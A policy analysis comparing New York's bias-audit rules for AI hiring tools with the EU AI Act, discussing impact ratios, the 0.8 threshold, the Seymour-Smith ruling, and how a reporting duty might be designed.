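The New York law gives the public a figure for each group, calculated with a known formula, which the AI Act does not guarantee. A vendor whose tool has equal error rates across groups cannot report them in place of an impact ratio of 0.76.

However, the figures are not directly comparable. One vendor's 0.85 may come from graduates applying to banks and another's from warehouse applicants. No public register collects the audits. Wright and colleagues recommend a common repository and a scope based on a tool's purpose, whatever weight the employer says it gives the score. The AI Act already has the beginnings of both in its EU database and its classification of hiring tools by use. Under that classification, an employer could not escape the rules just by lowering a score's weight from 40 to 30 percent.

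The categories would be harder to transfer. European employers have no equivalent of the American form, so a yearly ratio by ethnic group would require them to collect sensitive data on a large scale. Ratios by sex and age would be much easier to introduce.

Making a fixed ratio the test of what is lawful would also fit poorly with EU discrimination law. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court doubted that this gap was large enough on its own to indicate discrimination, but held that a smaller gap could do so if it persisted over a long period. The House of Lords later accepted that the rule had disadvantaged women, but found it justified. Under a cut-off of 0.8, the case would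 have ended before anyone considered how long the gap had lasted or whether the rule was justified.

But a law can require a ratio to be reported without making it a legal test. New York's consumer agency, for example, checks whether an audit exists and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The EU could likewise require providers to publish selection rates by sex and age for each type of job, and leave courts to decide what a gap means.

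The reply is legally convincing, but companies will still treat 0.8 as a target if everyone else does. Some may try to reach it with separate cut-off scores for men and women, despite the risk of direct discrimination. European employers would also have a reason to hide a low ratio, because applicants could use it against them in court. A reporting duty would therefore need a scope that companies cannot define themselves and an authority that looks for missing reports without waiting for a complaint.
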